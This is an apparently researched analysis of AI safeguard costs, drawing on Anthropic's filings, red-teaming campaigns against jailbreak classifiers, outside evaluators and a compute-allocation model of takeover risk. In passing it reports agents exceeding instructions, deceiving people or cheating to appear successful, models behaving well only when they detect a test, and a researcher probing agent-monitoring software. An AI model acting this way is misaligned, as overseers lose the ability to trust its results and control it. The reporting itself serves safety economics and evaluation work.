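# What AI safeguards cost, and whether skipping them gives followers a price edge

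## Which costs count as safeguards, and how do they reach the price?

AI safeguards are measures developers take to stop a model from causing harm. They include tests before launch, training the model to decline dangerous requests, software that screens traffic while customers use the model, the staff who do this work, and decisions to delay or withhold a release. Leaders, the developers at or near the frontier of capability, pay for these measures. Followers release comparable models later, usually at a lower price, and can leave out some of the safeguards. They may also free-ride by benefiting from leaders' safety spending (through published methods, for instance) without sharing the cost.

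Developers that take the most care are at a competitive disadvantage if skipping safeguards saves a lot of money. If it saves little, followers' low prices must have another cause. Few developers publish a safeguard budget, so most of the evidence is indirect and depends on which costs are counted.

Suppose two companies sell access to similar models and charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. The first company pays specialists to attack its model before launch, employs a safety team, passes every request through a second model that looks for dangerous content, and launches six weeks late because a test turned up a problem. The second company does none of this. Its price edge is how much less it can charge than the first company and still earn as much on each request. Cheaper chips, a smaller model, lower wages or a willingness to lose money may let it charge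 even less, but those further price cuts don't come from skipping safeguards.

### Fixed costs, marginal costs and forgone revenue

Sales growth affects the items on the first company's bill differently. The company pays a fixed cost once per model or once per year, however many people use the model. It pays a marginal cost on every request. Forgone revenue is money the company would have earned without the safeguard.

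| Item | Kind of cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (paid attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) and evaluations (structured tests, here mainly of dangerous capabilities) | Fixed, per model | The number of models and of risks under test |
| Safety staff and the computation they use for research | Fixed, per year | The size of the research programme |
| Classifiers (smaller models or added components that screen prompts and answers) | Fixed to build, marginal to run | Requests served |
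| A delayed launch or a paused training run | Forgone revenue | The length of the delay and the sales missed |
| False refusals (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) and customers whom usage rules exclude | Forgone revenue | The strictness of the safeguard and the ease of switching to a rival |

Safety training can also make a model somewhat less capable or more expensive to run, which researchers call the alignment tax. When the model is less capable, the company has to charge less or accept fewer sales.

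Forgone revenue is the hardest of these costs to observe because it has no entry of its own in a company's accounts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). With a delay like this, the revenue arrives later or goes to another company.

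### The cost per unit sold

For the costs that do appear in accounts, a short formula is enough:

safeguard cost per unit sold = F/Q + v·c

F is the fixed cost of safeguards over some period, Q the number of units sold in that period, and c the cost of serving one unit with the model alone. The remaining term, v, is the inference overhead: the extra computation that classifiers add, as a percentage of c. (Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.)

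Suppose a company sells a billion units a year, each a million tokens, at $5 per unit. It spends $50 million a year on safety testing and staff, and each unit costs $1 to serve, plus 5% for running classifiers. The fixed and marginal costs of its safeguards are then 5 cents each per unit, which together make up 2% of the price. If the company sells only 100 million units at the same price, the marginal cost stays at 5 cents but the fixed cost rises to 50 cents, and safeguards make up 11% of the price.

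Dividing by the price p gives the share of the price that goes to safeguards, F/(p·Q) + v·c/p. Ordinary accounts show both p·Q, which is revenue, and c/p, which is the share of revenue spent on serving customers, or one minus the gross margin. The safeguard share is therefore F/revenue + v·(1 − gross margin), which an outsider can use without knowing how many tokens a company sells.

Lost sales affect the price only indirectly. Each one lowers Q, which spreads the fixed cost over fewer units, and the company also loses the margin it would have earned on that sale.

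### Yardsticks from Anthropic's prospectus

Until late October 2026, outsiders had to guess at most of these quantities. The best figures now come from two Anthropic filings. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the prospectus for a planned public sale of shares, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, adds third-quarter results. The figures below are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which drew on the first filing. Lines with an asterisk are the outlet's own estimates or calculations.

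| | January to June 2026 | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $1.16 billion |
| Total spending on compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $2.38 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Free use of Claude, upper estimate* | $640 million | $119 million |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, lower estimate* | $5.93 billion | $1.20 billion |
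| Gross margin* | 85% | 12% |
| Margin once partner fees and marketing are also paid* | 66% | 2% |

Anthropic's three main costs are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. None of these is specific to safeguards, and all three include compute. Anthropic manages its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and serving. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of the first-half compute bill went to training, research and internal use, at most 27% to paid serving and about 7% to free access. This breakdown gives no training cost for any single model, so a testing bill of a few million dollars per model can only be compared with the whole $5.93 billion.

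The newsletter thezvi argues, after a close reading of the prospectus, that the company downplays its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company about to sell shares has an obvious motive to do this, so the lack of a separate line for safeguards in its accounts is poor evidence that it spends little on them.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which cites the amendment. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges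 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Over the first nine months, compute accounted for $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The 85% margin covers January to June, and the more expensive capacity may have lowered it since.

### Why a thin margin magnifies the same overhead

Anthropic's gross margin rose sharply between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. In the first period, serving customers cost 88 cents per dollar of revenue, so an illustrative 10% overhead on serving costs would have cost 8.8 cents. A year later, serving customers cost just under 15 cents per dollar, and the same overhead would have cost 1.5 cents.

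The contrast is sharper when one looks at what the seller has left. With 12 cents of gross profit per dollar, an extra cost of 8.8 cents takes nearly three quarters of it. With 85 cents, an extra 1.5 cents takes less than 2%. (The reported serving costs probably include whatever classifiers Anthropic already ran on paid traffic. If so, the calculation slightly overstates the burden: for a 10% overhead, the 1.5 cents become 1.3.)

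A follower that sells close to cost is in the position Anthropic was in in early 2025. If its serving cost per request equals the leader's, skipping classifiers would save both companies the same amount per request, but that amount is a larger share of the follower's lower price. Companies with the thinnest margins therefore have the strongest incentive to skip classifiers.

Fixed costs follow a similar pattern, with sales volume in place of margin. A safeguard programme costing $100 million per half-year would have taken 8.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 0.6% in the first half of 2026. At the same rate, $200 million a year, it would have taken 1.5% of the 2025 revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest rival, which was $13.07 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats that revenue figure as reported rather than filed. A follower with annual sales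 of $500 million would have to spend 40% of its revenue on the same programme. Skipping fixed safeguards therefore saves smaller companies more in proportion to their sales, although they could presumably run smaller programmes.

F can also rise. Anthropic warns in its amended risk factors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo explains that this would trigger extra safety rules. These costs rise in steps, when a model crosses a threshold, so a company's past spending is a poor guide to its spending the next year.

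### Complications in reading the 85%

Anthropic's accounting for cloud-marketplace sales slightly inflates its gross margin. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that when a business buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. These marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and fees to partners grew by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that increase from revenue leaves $13.6 billion, and a serving cost of $2.38 billion then implies a margin of about 82%. This barely changes the overhead calculation, since a 10% overhead takes 1.8 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 1.5.

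Free users matter about as much, because screening their requests with classifiers also costs money but brings in no revenue. Adding the $640 million upper estimate for free access raises total serving costs to $3.02 billion, or 18.5% of gross revenue. A 10% overhead on that total rises to 1.9 cents per dollar of gross revenue.

A shortage of computers could matter far more. The term v·c assumes that a company can always buy a little more computation at its average cost, but Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. On a fixed stock of machines, an overhead of 10% cuts the number of requests the company can answer by about 9%. If customers are waiting, it loses close to 9% of its potential revenue, six times the 1.5% from the ordinary calculation. This is an upper bound, because the company can move machines from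 research to serving or rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter at a price "significantly" above that of its long contracts. Screening on spare capacity costs almost nothing, because Anthropic owes many of its payments whether or not it uses the machines. The average serving cost is a sensible middle value for c, but the true figure varies with market conditions.

Even a cost that the formula measures correctly may never reach the customer. A seller with an 85% gross margin can absorb a cent or two per dollar without changing its list price, though it must also cover research and partner fees from that margin. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, was 15% in that quarter. A cost of 1.5% of revenue would equal a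 tenth of that margin. Prices also move by larger amounts for other reasons. Nolan found in the filing that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. She linked these cuts to possible pressure from cheaper competitors.

### The narrow and the broad count

This analysis requires separating safeguards from ordinary product work, which is often impossible. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for, and also turns a raw text predictor into something people will pay to use. Guarding a model's parameters against theft keeps them away from criminals and protects the company's most valuable asset. Software that watches accounts for misuse also catches payment fraud. Accountants call such expenses joint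 costs, and no rule for dividing them between their purposes is uniquely correct.

A broad count of safeguard costs includes everything that makes harm less likely, even if it also serves other purposes. A narrow count includes only what a company could drop while still selling a comparable product to the same customers, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, waiting weeks for the results, or running a classifier that blocks such help.

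The choice of which costs to count as safeguards can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on computation for training, research and internal use, and 1% of that is $59 million, or 0.4% of first-half revenue. If a narrow count assigned 1% of that computation to safeguards and a broad count assigned 10%, it would account for 0.4% of the price under the narrow count and 3.6% under the broad one. That difference is larger than the effect of adding the illustrative classifiers.

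The narrow count is the right one for measuring the price edge, because a follower saves nothing by leaving out work that its customers demand. The broad count sets an upper limit on the saving. Which safeguards belong in the narrow count depends on who is buying. Banks, for example, may insist that a model resist manipulation by outsiders, which makes that resistance part of the product for a company that sells to them. A company that serves hobbyists can drop the same feature and lose very few customers. Two followers with identical models can therefore save different amounts.

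## What do red-teaming and evaluations cost per model?

A large developer probably spends between $2 million and $18 million on testing each major model. This range is based on published hours, salaries, prizes and contracts, with assumptions filling the gaps. Even the upper figure is small compared with the cost of training. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the 2023 level. Testing would add between 0.4% and 3.6% to the cost of a $500 million run.

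### What a developer buys

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes testing in two stages. The developer first checks whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a set threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then tests whether they hold. A follower whose model stays below the threshold therefore spends less on testing, even if it follows the full process.

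Most of the money goes on people. An in-house team writes and runs the tests, outside evaluators repeat some of them or add their own, and red-teamers attack the safeguards for a fee or a prize. Some tests also need human volunteers. A human baseline measures how well or how quickly skilled people do the same task as the model. An uplift trial, sometimes run in a laboratory, compares novices who have the model's help with novices who don't.

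Developers also repeat tests, typically during training, before release and after it. Twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, and nine of these covered when to run evaluations, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

Human baselines become expensive as tasks get longer. Paying one person $100 an hour for a 200-hour task costs $20,000, so having three people do each of ten such tasks costs $600,000. The developer can reuse the results for later models until the tasks become too easy for them. Paying 100 novices $50 an hour for 80 hours in an uplift trial costs $400,000. Laboratory space, materials and supervision could plausibly raise that to $1 million.

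### The price of an hour of red-teaming

The best public count of red-teaming hours comes from Anthropic's tests of its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes a model answer a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one, but nobody found one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts against a newer version. The top prizes in the campaigns for that version ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

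Prize contests are a cheap way to buy red-teaming hours. In a week-long public challenge in 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four entrants who got through every level. That works out at about $15 an hour, a low rate because only those four were paid.

Salaried experts cost much more. METR's 2024 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists staff and officers who earned between about $145,000 and $268,000, including pay from related organisations. Over a 2,000-hour year, that is $72 to $134 an hour. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives €424,906 as the highest salary found for a red-teaming post at Anthropic, or about $244 an hour at $1.15 to the euro. The table applies three rates from this range to the hours above.

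| Test | Hours | At $15 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, 2025 | 3,000 | $45,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 3,700 | $55,500 | $370,000 | $925,000 |
| Newest classifiers, 2026 | 1,736 | $26,000 | $174,000 | $434,000 |
| All four versions in the 2026 paper | 14,800 (estimate) | $222,000 | $1.5 million | $3.7 million |

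The last row includes testing during development. Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of the system, with about 1.69 million attempts in all. If every version took as much time per attempt as the newest one, the testers spent roughly 14,800 hours.

The cheapest rate, $15, understates what a convincing test costs. For one of the intermediate versions, no participant in the prize programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The rate also excludes the cost of the staff who judge entries, the company that runs the programme and the free use of the model.

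Better safeguards also make each flaw more expensive to find, because testers need more attempts. Against the oldest of the four versions, testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts, or one in about 53,000. Against the newest, they found one in 198,000 attempts. That is almost four times as many attempts per flaw, although the second rate is uncertain because it rests on a single discovery.

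### Who pays for outside evaluators

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay. Its revenue of $13.6 million came almost entirely from donations, and none came from selling services. Its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that AI companies give METR free access to their models for evaluations. A developer's own expense is therefore mostly computation and the staff time spent helping the evaluators. As long as donors cover the rest, a follower saves very little by turning outside evaluators away.

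METR's work has since become more ambitious. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR published a risk assessment between March and June 2026, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Dividing METR's 2024 spending equally among the four companies gives $2.1 million each, but METR has hired more people since then.

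Developers use several evaluators, so a developer's evaluation costs could exceed METR's budget. British and American government institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. In October 2026, Epoch AI, which runs independent tests of model capabilities, received a $22.7 million grant to support all of its research, according to its *Support Us* page. If one developer paid that sum plus METR's entire 2024 spending in a single year, the total would be $31 million, or 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-half pace.

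Governments also pay for some of this work. The European Commission offered €9 million for technical help in assessing severe risks from AI models, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The six contracts included one of €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and one of €2 million for cyberattacks, according to the forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says that FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN contract, and that the group must deliver descriptions of the threats, tests for them and assessments of leading models. Since the contract covers more than one developer, €1.8 million is a generous estimate of the cost of outside testing for CBRN risks in a single model.

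Closer oversight would cost more. thezvi expects Anthropic to go ahead with "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, even if its rivals don't. Ten of them working full time at $250 an hour would cost $5 million a year.

### Why testing is getting more expensive

Ben Cottier estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". One reason is that models now use far more computation on each task. Models that reason at length before answering produce more tokens, and the newest ones have sometimes also cost more per token. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1-pro cost $600 per million output tokens in early 2025, compared with $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

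Long tasks use many more tokens. If an agent uses 50 million tokens per attempt at $5 per million, each attempt costs $250, and running 200 tasks ten times each costs $500,000. A developer testing its own model pays only the cost of serving it, about $75,000 at Anthropic's first-half margin, though a shortage of computers can push the real cost close to the full $500,000.

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers need to run each task repeatedly. If a model completes a task half the time, ten attempts give a success rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points, and cutting that to 8 points takes 40 attempts. For a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour that happens once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts, which cost $750,000 at $250 each.

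METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely exceeded their instructions or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Some runs that looked successful involved cheating, so a person or another model has to check the records. If a person spends 30 minutes on each of 2,000 attempts at $100 an hour, the checking adds $100,000.

Models that can detect a test may behave well only when they detect one. Anthropic's draft prospectus called this possibility a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Repeating a test doesn't help if the model detects it every time. METR gave little weight to standard tests of how models tend to behave and to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It relied more on real incidents, confidential information from the companies and its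 researcher's work inside Anthropic, all of which take more skilled labour than an automated test.

Followers avoid part of this increase. Cottier pointed out that a given level of capability soon becomes much cheaper to run. A follower that matches last year's best model can often run last year's tests on a cheaper model, using human baselines that others have already paid for.

### What AI laws add

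The most detailed cost estimate for Europe's AI Act predates the final law. In December 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. For the largest models it considered, internal evaluations would cost €644,000, external evaluations €410,000, and technical documents and quality management €360,000. The total of €1.4 million was 0.07% of the estimated €2 billion cost of building such a model. For models trained with a hundredth of the computation, compliance would still cost about €824,000, or 1.34% of the cost of building them.

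Two of the group's choices make these shares look small. It counted only the work that the law would require beyond the red-teaming companies already did. It also compared that work with the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. €1.4 million is about 0.3% of the cost of a $500 million training run. The group used its results to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low number. But it also assumed San Francisco salaries, which raised its estimate because it put them at two to three times European ones.

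The EU's code of practice for complying with the final AI Act gives no cost. It says only that assessing and reducing severe risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The same article cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that covers "high-risk" systems, which have separate rules under the Act. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage judged the draft's toughest requirements mostly feasible for big companies. His assessment suggests that large developers could bear the cost, but it doesn't include a figure.

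California's official cost estimate for SB 53, its law on openness about severe AI risks, covers the state's spending but not developers'. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. Another agency wanted $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster. The estimate is for a July 2025 draft that still included yearly independent audits from 2030 and made the Attorney General responsible for incident reports. In the version lawmakers passed, the Office of Emergency Services publishes yearly incident reports, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

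As a rough guide, if a developer needed as many people to comply with SB 53 as the state expected to need to enforce it, it would spend $2 million a year, or 0.006% of Anthropic's annualized first-half revenue. *SB 53 FAQs*, which supports the bill, calls the extra cost "minimal" for a company that already complies with New York's RAISE Act and a similar Michigan bill. That extra cost excludes work the three have in common. If all three require the same safety policy, the company still has to write it once, and the cost is counted under whichever came first.

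There appears to be no published estimate of what the RAISE Act costs developers. When *SB 53 FAQs* was published, the bill required developers to publish a safety policy and report incidents to the state, so the $2 million guess for California is a reasonable stand-in.

The annual audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires don't seem to have a published price either. The nearest comparisons vary widely. A British government notice, Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, records offers of about £64,000 for an outside review of how the country's AI Security Institute assesses risk. An auditor who mainly reads documents might charge a developer a similar amount, about $85,000. One who also repeats some of the tests might charge closer to the €410,000 that The Future Society allowed for external evaluation.

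### The annual bill

The table combines these figures into a low and a high case, with all totals estimated. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive, so the number of releases matters as much as the cost of each. The low case assumes four major releases a year and the high case eight.

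| Cost per model | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| In-house testers | $0.7 million (five people for about five months) | $5.0 million (40 people, 500 hours each, at $250 an hour) |
| Outside evaluators | $0.5 million (The Future Society's estimate) | $2.1 million (a contract the size of the EU's €1.8 million one) |
| Red-teamers | $0.2 million (1,736 hours at $100) | $3.7 million (14,800 hours at $250) |
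| Human baselines and uplift trials | None (earlier results reused) | $1.6 million |
| Computation for agent tests | $0.1 million (2,000 attempts at serving cost) | $5.0 million (20,000 attempts at full price) |
| Documents and quality management | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| **Total per model** | **$1.9 million** | **$17.8 million** |
| Embedded evaluators, per year | None | $5 million |
| **Total per year** | **$7.6 million** | **$147 million** |

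Doubling Anthropic's first-half results gives annual revenue of $32.6 billion and spending of at least $11.9 billion on computation for training, research and internal use. The low case is 0.02% of that revenue and 0.06% of that spending. The high case is 0.45% of the revenue and 1.2% of the spending.

The actual cost probably falls well inside this range. The low case is too low for a leading company, because The Future Society's figures for staff and outside evaluators leave out the testing that companies already did. The high case assumes a full set of new tests for every release, although models from the same family can share many of them, and it values all computation at full price. Some in-house testers are permanent safety staff, so adding this cost to the whole safety payroll would count them twice.

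The same testing programme would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and the programme would have cost between 0.17% and 3.2% of that.

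## What do safety staff and safety research cost?

Safety staff and the compute they use probably cost Anthropic between $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion a year, or 2.6% to 4.9% of its revenue. That is at least five times the upper estimate for testing its models. The compute figure comes from Anthropic's disclosures, but the staff figure depends on guesses about how many people work on safety.

### Staff and pay

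Developers rarely say how many of their employees work on safety. In Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi found a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026 and revenue of about $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. If, for example, a tenth of the staff worked on safety and each cost the company $660,000 a year, the safety payroll would be 1% of revenue.

Pay is a little easier to estimate than headcount. The Anthropic red-teaming salary that The Future Society found in 2023 is worth about $489,000. Shares and benefits add to that, so a plausible range is $500,000 to $1 million per person. If 5% to 15% of employees work on safety, that is 265 to 795 people, at a cost of $130 million to $800 million a year.

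In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, nearly 3% of its staff, to security, reliability and privacy work. At the same rates, these engineers cost $75 million to $150 million a year. Anthropic was already paying them, so the move's immediate effect was to reduce product work, not to increase spending.

The best-known count of OpenAI's safety staff dates from August 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune that the company had about 16 people working on the safety of very advanced AI, down from about 30. Even at $1 million each, 30 people would cost $30 million a year, or 0.2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The count covers only one kind of safety work, and including security staff and the people who investigate misuse would make it much higher.

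### What Anthropic's 6% measures

Business Today wrote that Anthropic dedicated 6% of its computing power to safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave a range of 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research.

Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. It covers only research computing, not the computing used to serve customers, so it presumably excludes the classifiers that screen customers' requests.

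The outlets also disagree about what the 12% measures. Soni and Globes both described it as the safety share of the research that AI carried out itself, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to all AI-driven work. The first reading is more likely because Ghaffary's range also fits it.

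Anthropic called its numbers conservative because, when computing power advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want developers to publish regular, audited accounts of their compute. They would apply a stricter rule, counting work as capability research if it improved capabilities at all, which would probably push Anthropic's safety share below 6%. Their made-up example account gives 64% of compute to capability research, 4% to other research and another 4% to safeguard classifiers. The choice of base matters here, because other research is about 6% of research compute but only 4% of total compute.

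Applying the 6% to all compute instead of research compute also inflates the cost. Six percent of the whole first-half compute bill of $8.95 billion is $0.54 billion, or 3.3% of revenue. Research compute was at least $5.93 billion, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and at most $6.57 billion, which is everything except paid serving. Six percent of that is $0.36 billion to $0.39 billion, or 2.2% to 2.4% of revenue.

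Even this lower range may be too high, because the $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude. The estimate also applies data from one week in July to the previous six months. Compute spending rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If two thirds of that went to research and safety still took 6% of the research portion, safety compute cost about $0.4 billion that quarter. Revenue also grew, so this would still be about 2.3% of revenue.

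The cost is much larger relative to profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating income in the first half of 2026 was $1,618 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Without any safety compute, that income would have been 22% to 24% higher.

### OpenAI's 20% and the call for a third

Other well-known figures for safety spending are promises or recommendations, and each is a share of a different total. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both figures.

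| | Base | Cost if applied to Anthropic's first half of 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's measurement | Research compute, one week | $0.36–0.39 billion | 2.2–2.4% |
| OpenAI's pledge | All compute secured by July 2023 | $1.8 billion | 11% |
| Bengio and colleagues' call | Research budgets | $2.0–2.2 billion (compute only) | 12–13% |

The OpenAI row overstates the pledge, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, that amount would fall to 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

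OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. It disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20%. The episode suggests that safety research loses out when compute is scarce, even at a company that publicly promised it a share.

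Outside auditors could make a promise like this harder to drop. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes a minimum share of compute for safety, which auditors working inside the companies would check. Since safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, the auditors would only check that developers published nearly all the code and results from that compute. Publication would also make it easier for followers to use the research for free.

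### What the same compute could have earned

When a company has more demand than it can serve, the purchase price of safety compute understates its opportunity cost, which is the value of its best alternative use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.84 for every dollar it spent on paid serving. If all the safety compute had served customers at that rate, it would have earned $3.7 billion using the loose figure of $0.54 billion, or $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion (15% to 17% of revenue) using the corrected range.

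That is an upper limit, because it assumes Anthropic could have sold about 15% more service at the same average price, and the customers already buying are probably the ones willing to pay most. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, so a price cut increases sales only slightly more than is needed to offset the lower price. With an illustrative elasticity of 1.1, selling 15% more would raise revenue by just 1.3%, or $0.2 billion, which is less than the compute cost. Anthropic would probably have done better, since it had customers waiting at its existing prices.

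The ceiling also assumes that all of the freed compute would have gone to paying customers, but Anthropic could have used some of it for capability work. If Anthropic had divided it the same way as the rest of its compute, about 28% would have gone to paying customers and brought in roughly $0.7 billion. Some of the machines might also have been unsuitable, since Anthropic warns that changes in its needs may leave it with infrastructure that doesn't fit them.

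Compute scarcity matters less over longer periods. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A company that plans for safety research can order the extra machines in advance, which brings the cost down towards the purchase price. A follower with no customers waiting for compute saves only the purchase price by skipping this research, even when compute is scarce.

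### Gan's model of who should give up compute

A developer that wants to spend more compute on safety can take it from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare the two. In the model, a regulator divides one company's compute to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator also limits how much service customers lose and lets no capability milestone be delayed by more than 12 months.

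The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75%, a judgment he took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also runs the model at 25%. He describes the results as conditional on these judgments, so they aren't forecasts.

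Three assumptions about diminishing returns drive the results:

- The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. Halving the research share cuts the speed to 71% at any given date and level of capability. The takeoff period then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18, because the company's compute keeps growing during the delay.
- Half of safety learning at the starting allocation needs no compute of its own, and the rest rises with the square root of safety compute. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
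- The value of service to customers also rises with the square root of the compute they get. Reducing their share from 45% to 35.2% costs them 11.5% of that value, although they lose 22% of their compute.

In the main case, customers can lose at most that 11.5% over the takeoff period. If they give up all the extra compute, the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers that chance to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

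Taking the compute from capability research slows that research, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives but also prolongs exposure to danger at each level. In the main case, the extra time outweighs the longer exposure, and a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But each percentage point taken from capability research also delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models and for any compute freed when capability research ends.

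The choice depends on how much customers gain when the takeoff period ends, which Gan calls the finishing premium:

finishing premium = √(customers' share afterwards / customers' share before) − 1

Taking compute from capability research is cheaper than taking it from customers if this premium is below 34%. Customers have 35.2% of the compute before the end, so the premium is below 34% if their share afterwards is below 63.5%. If customers get all the freed compute, their share rises to 95% and the premium is 64%, so the compute should come from them. If the freed machines can't serve customers, their share only returns to 45% and the premium is 13%, so capability research should give up some compute as well.

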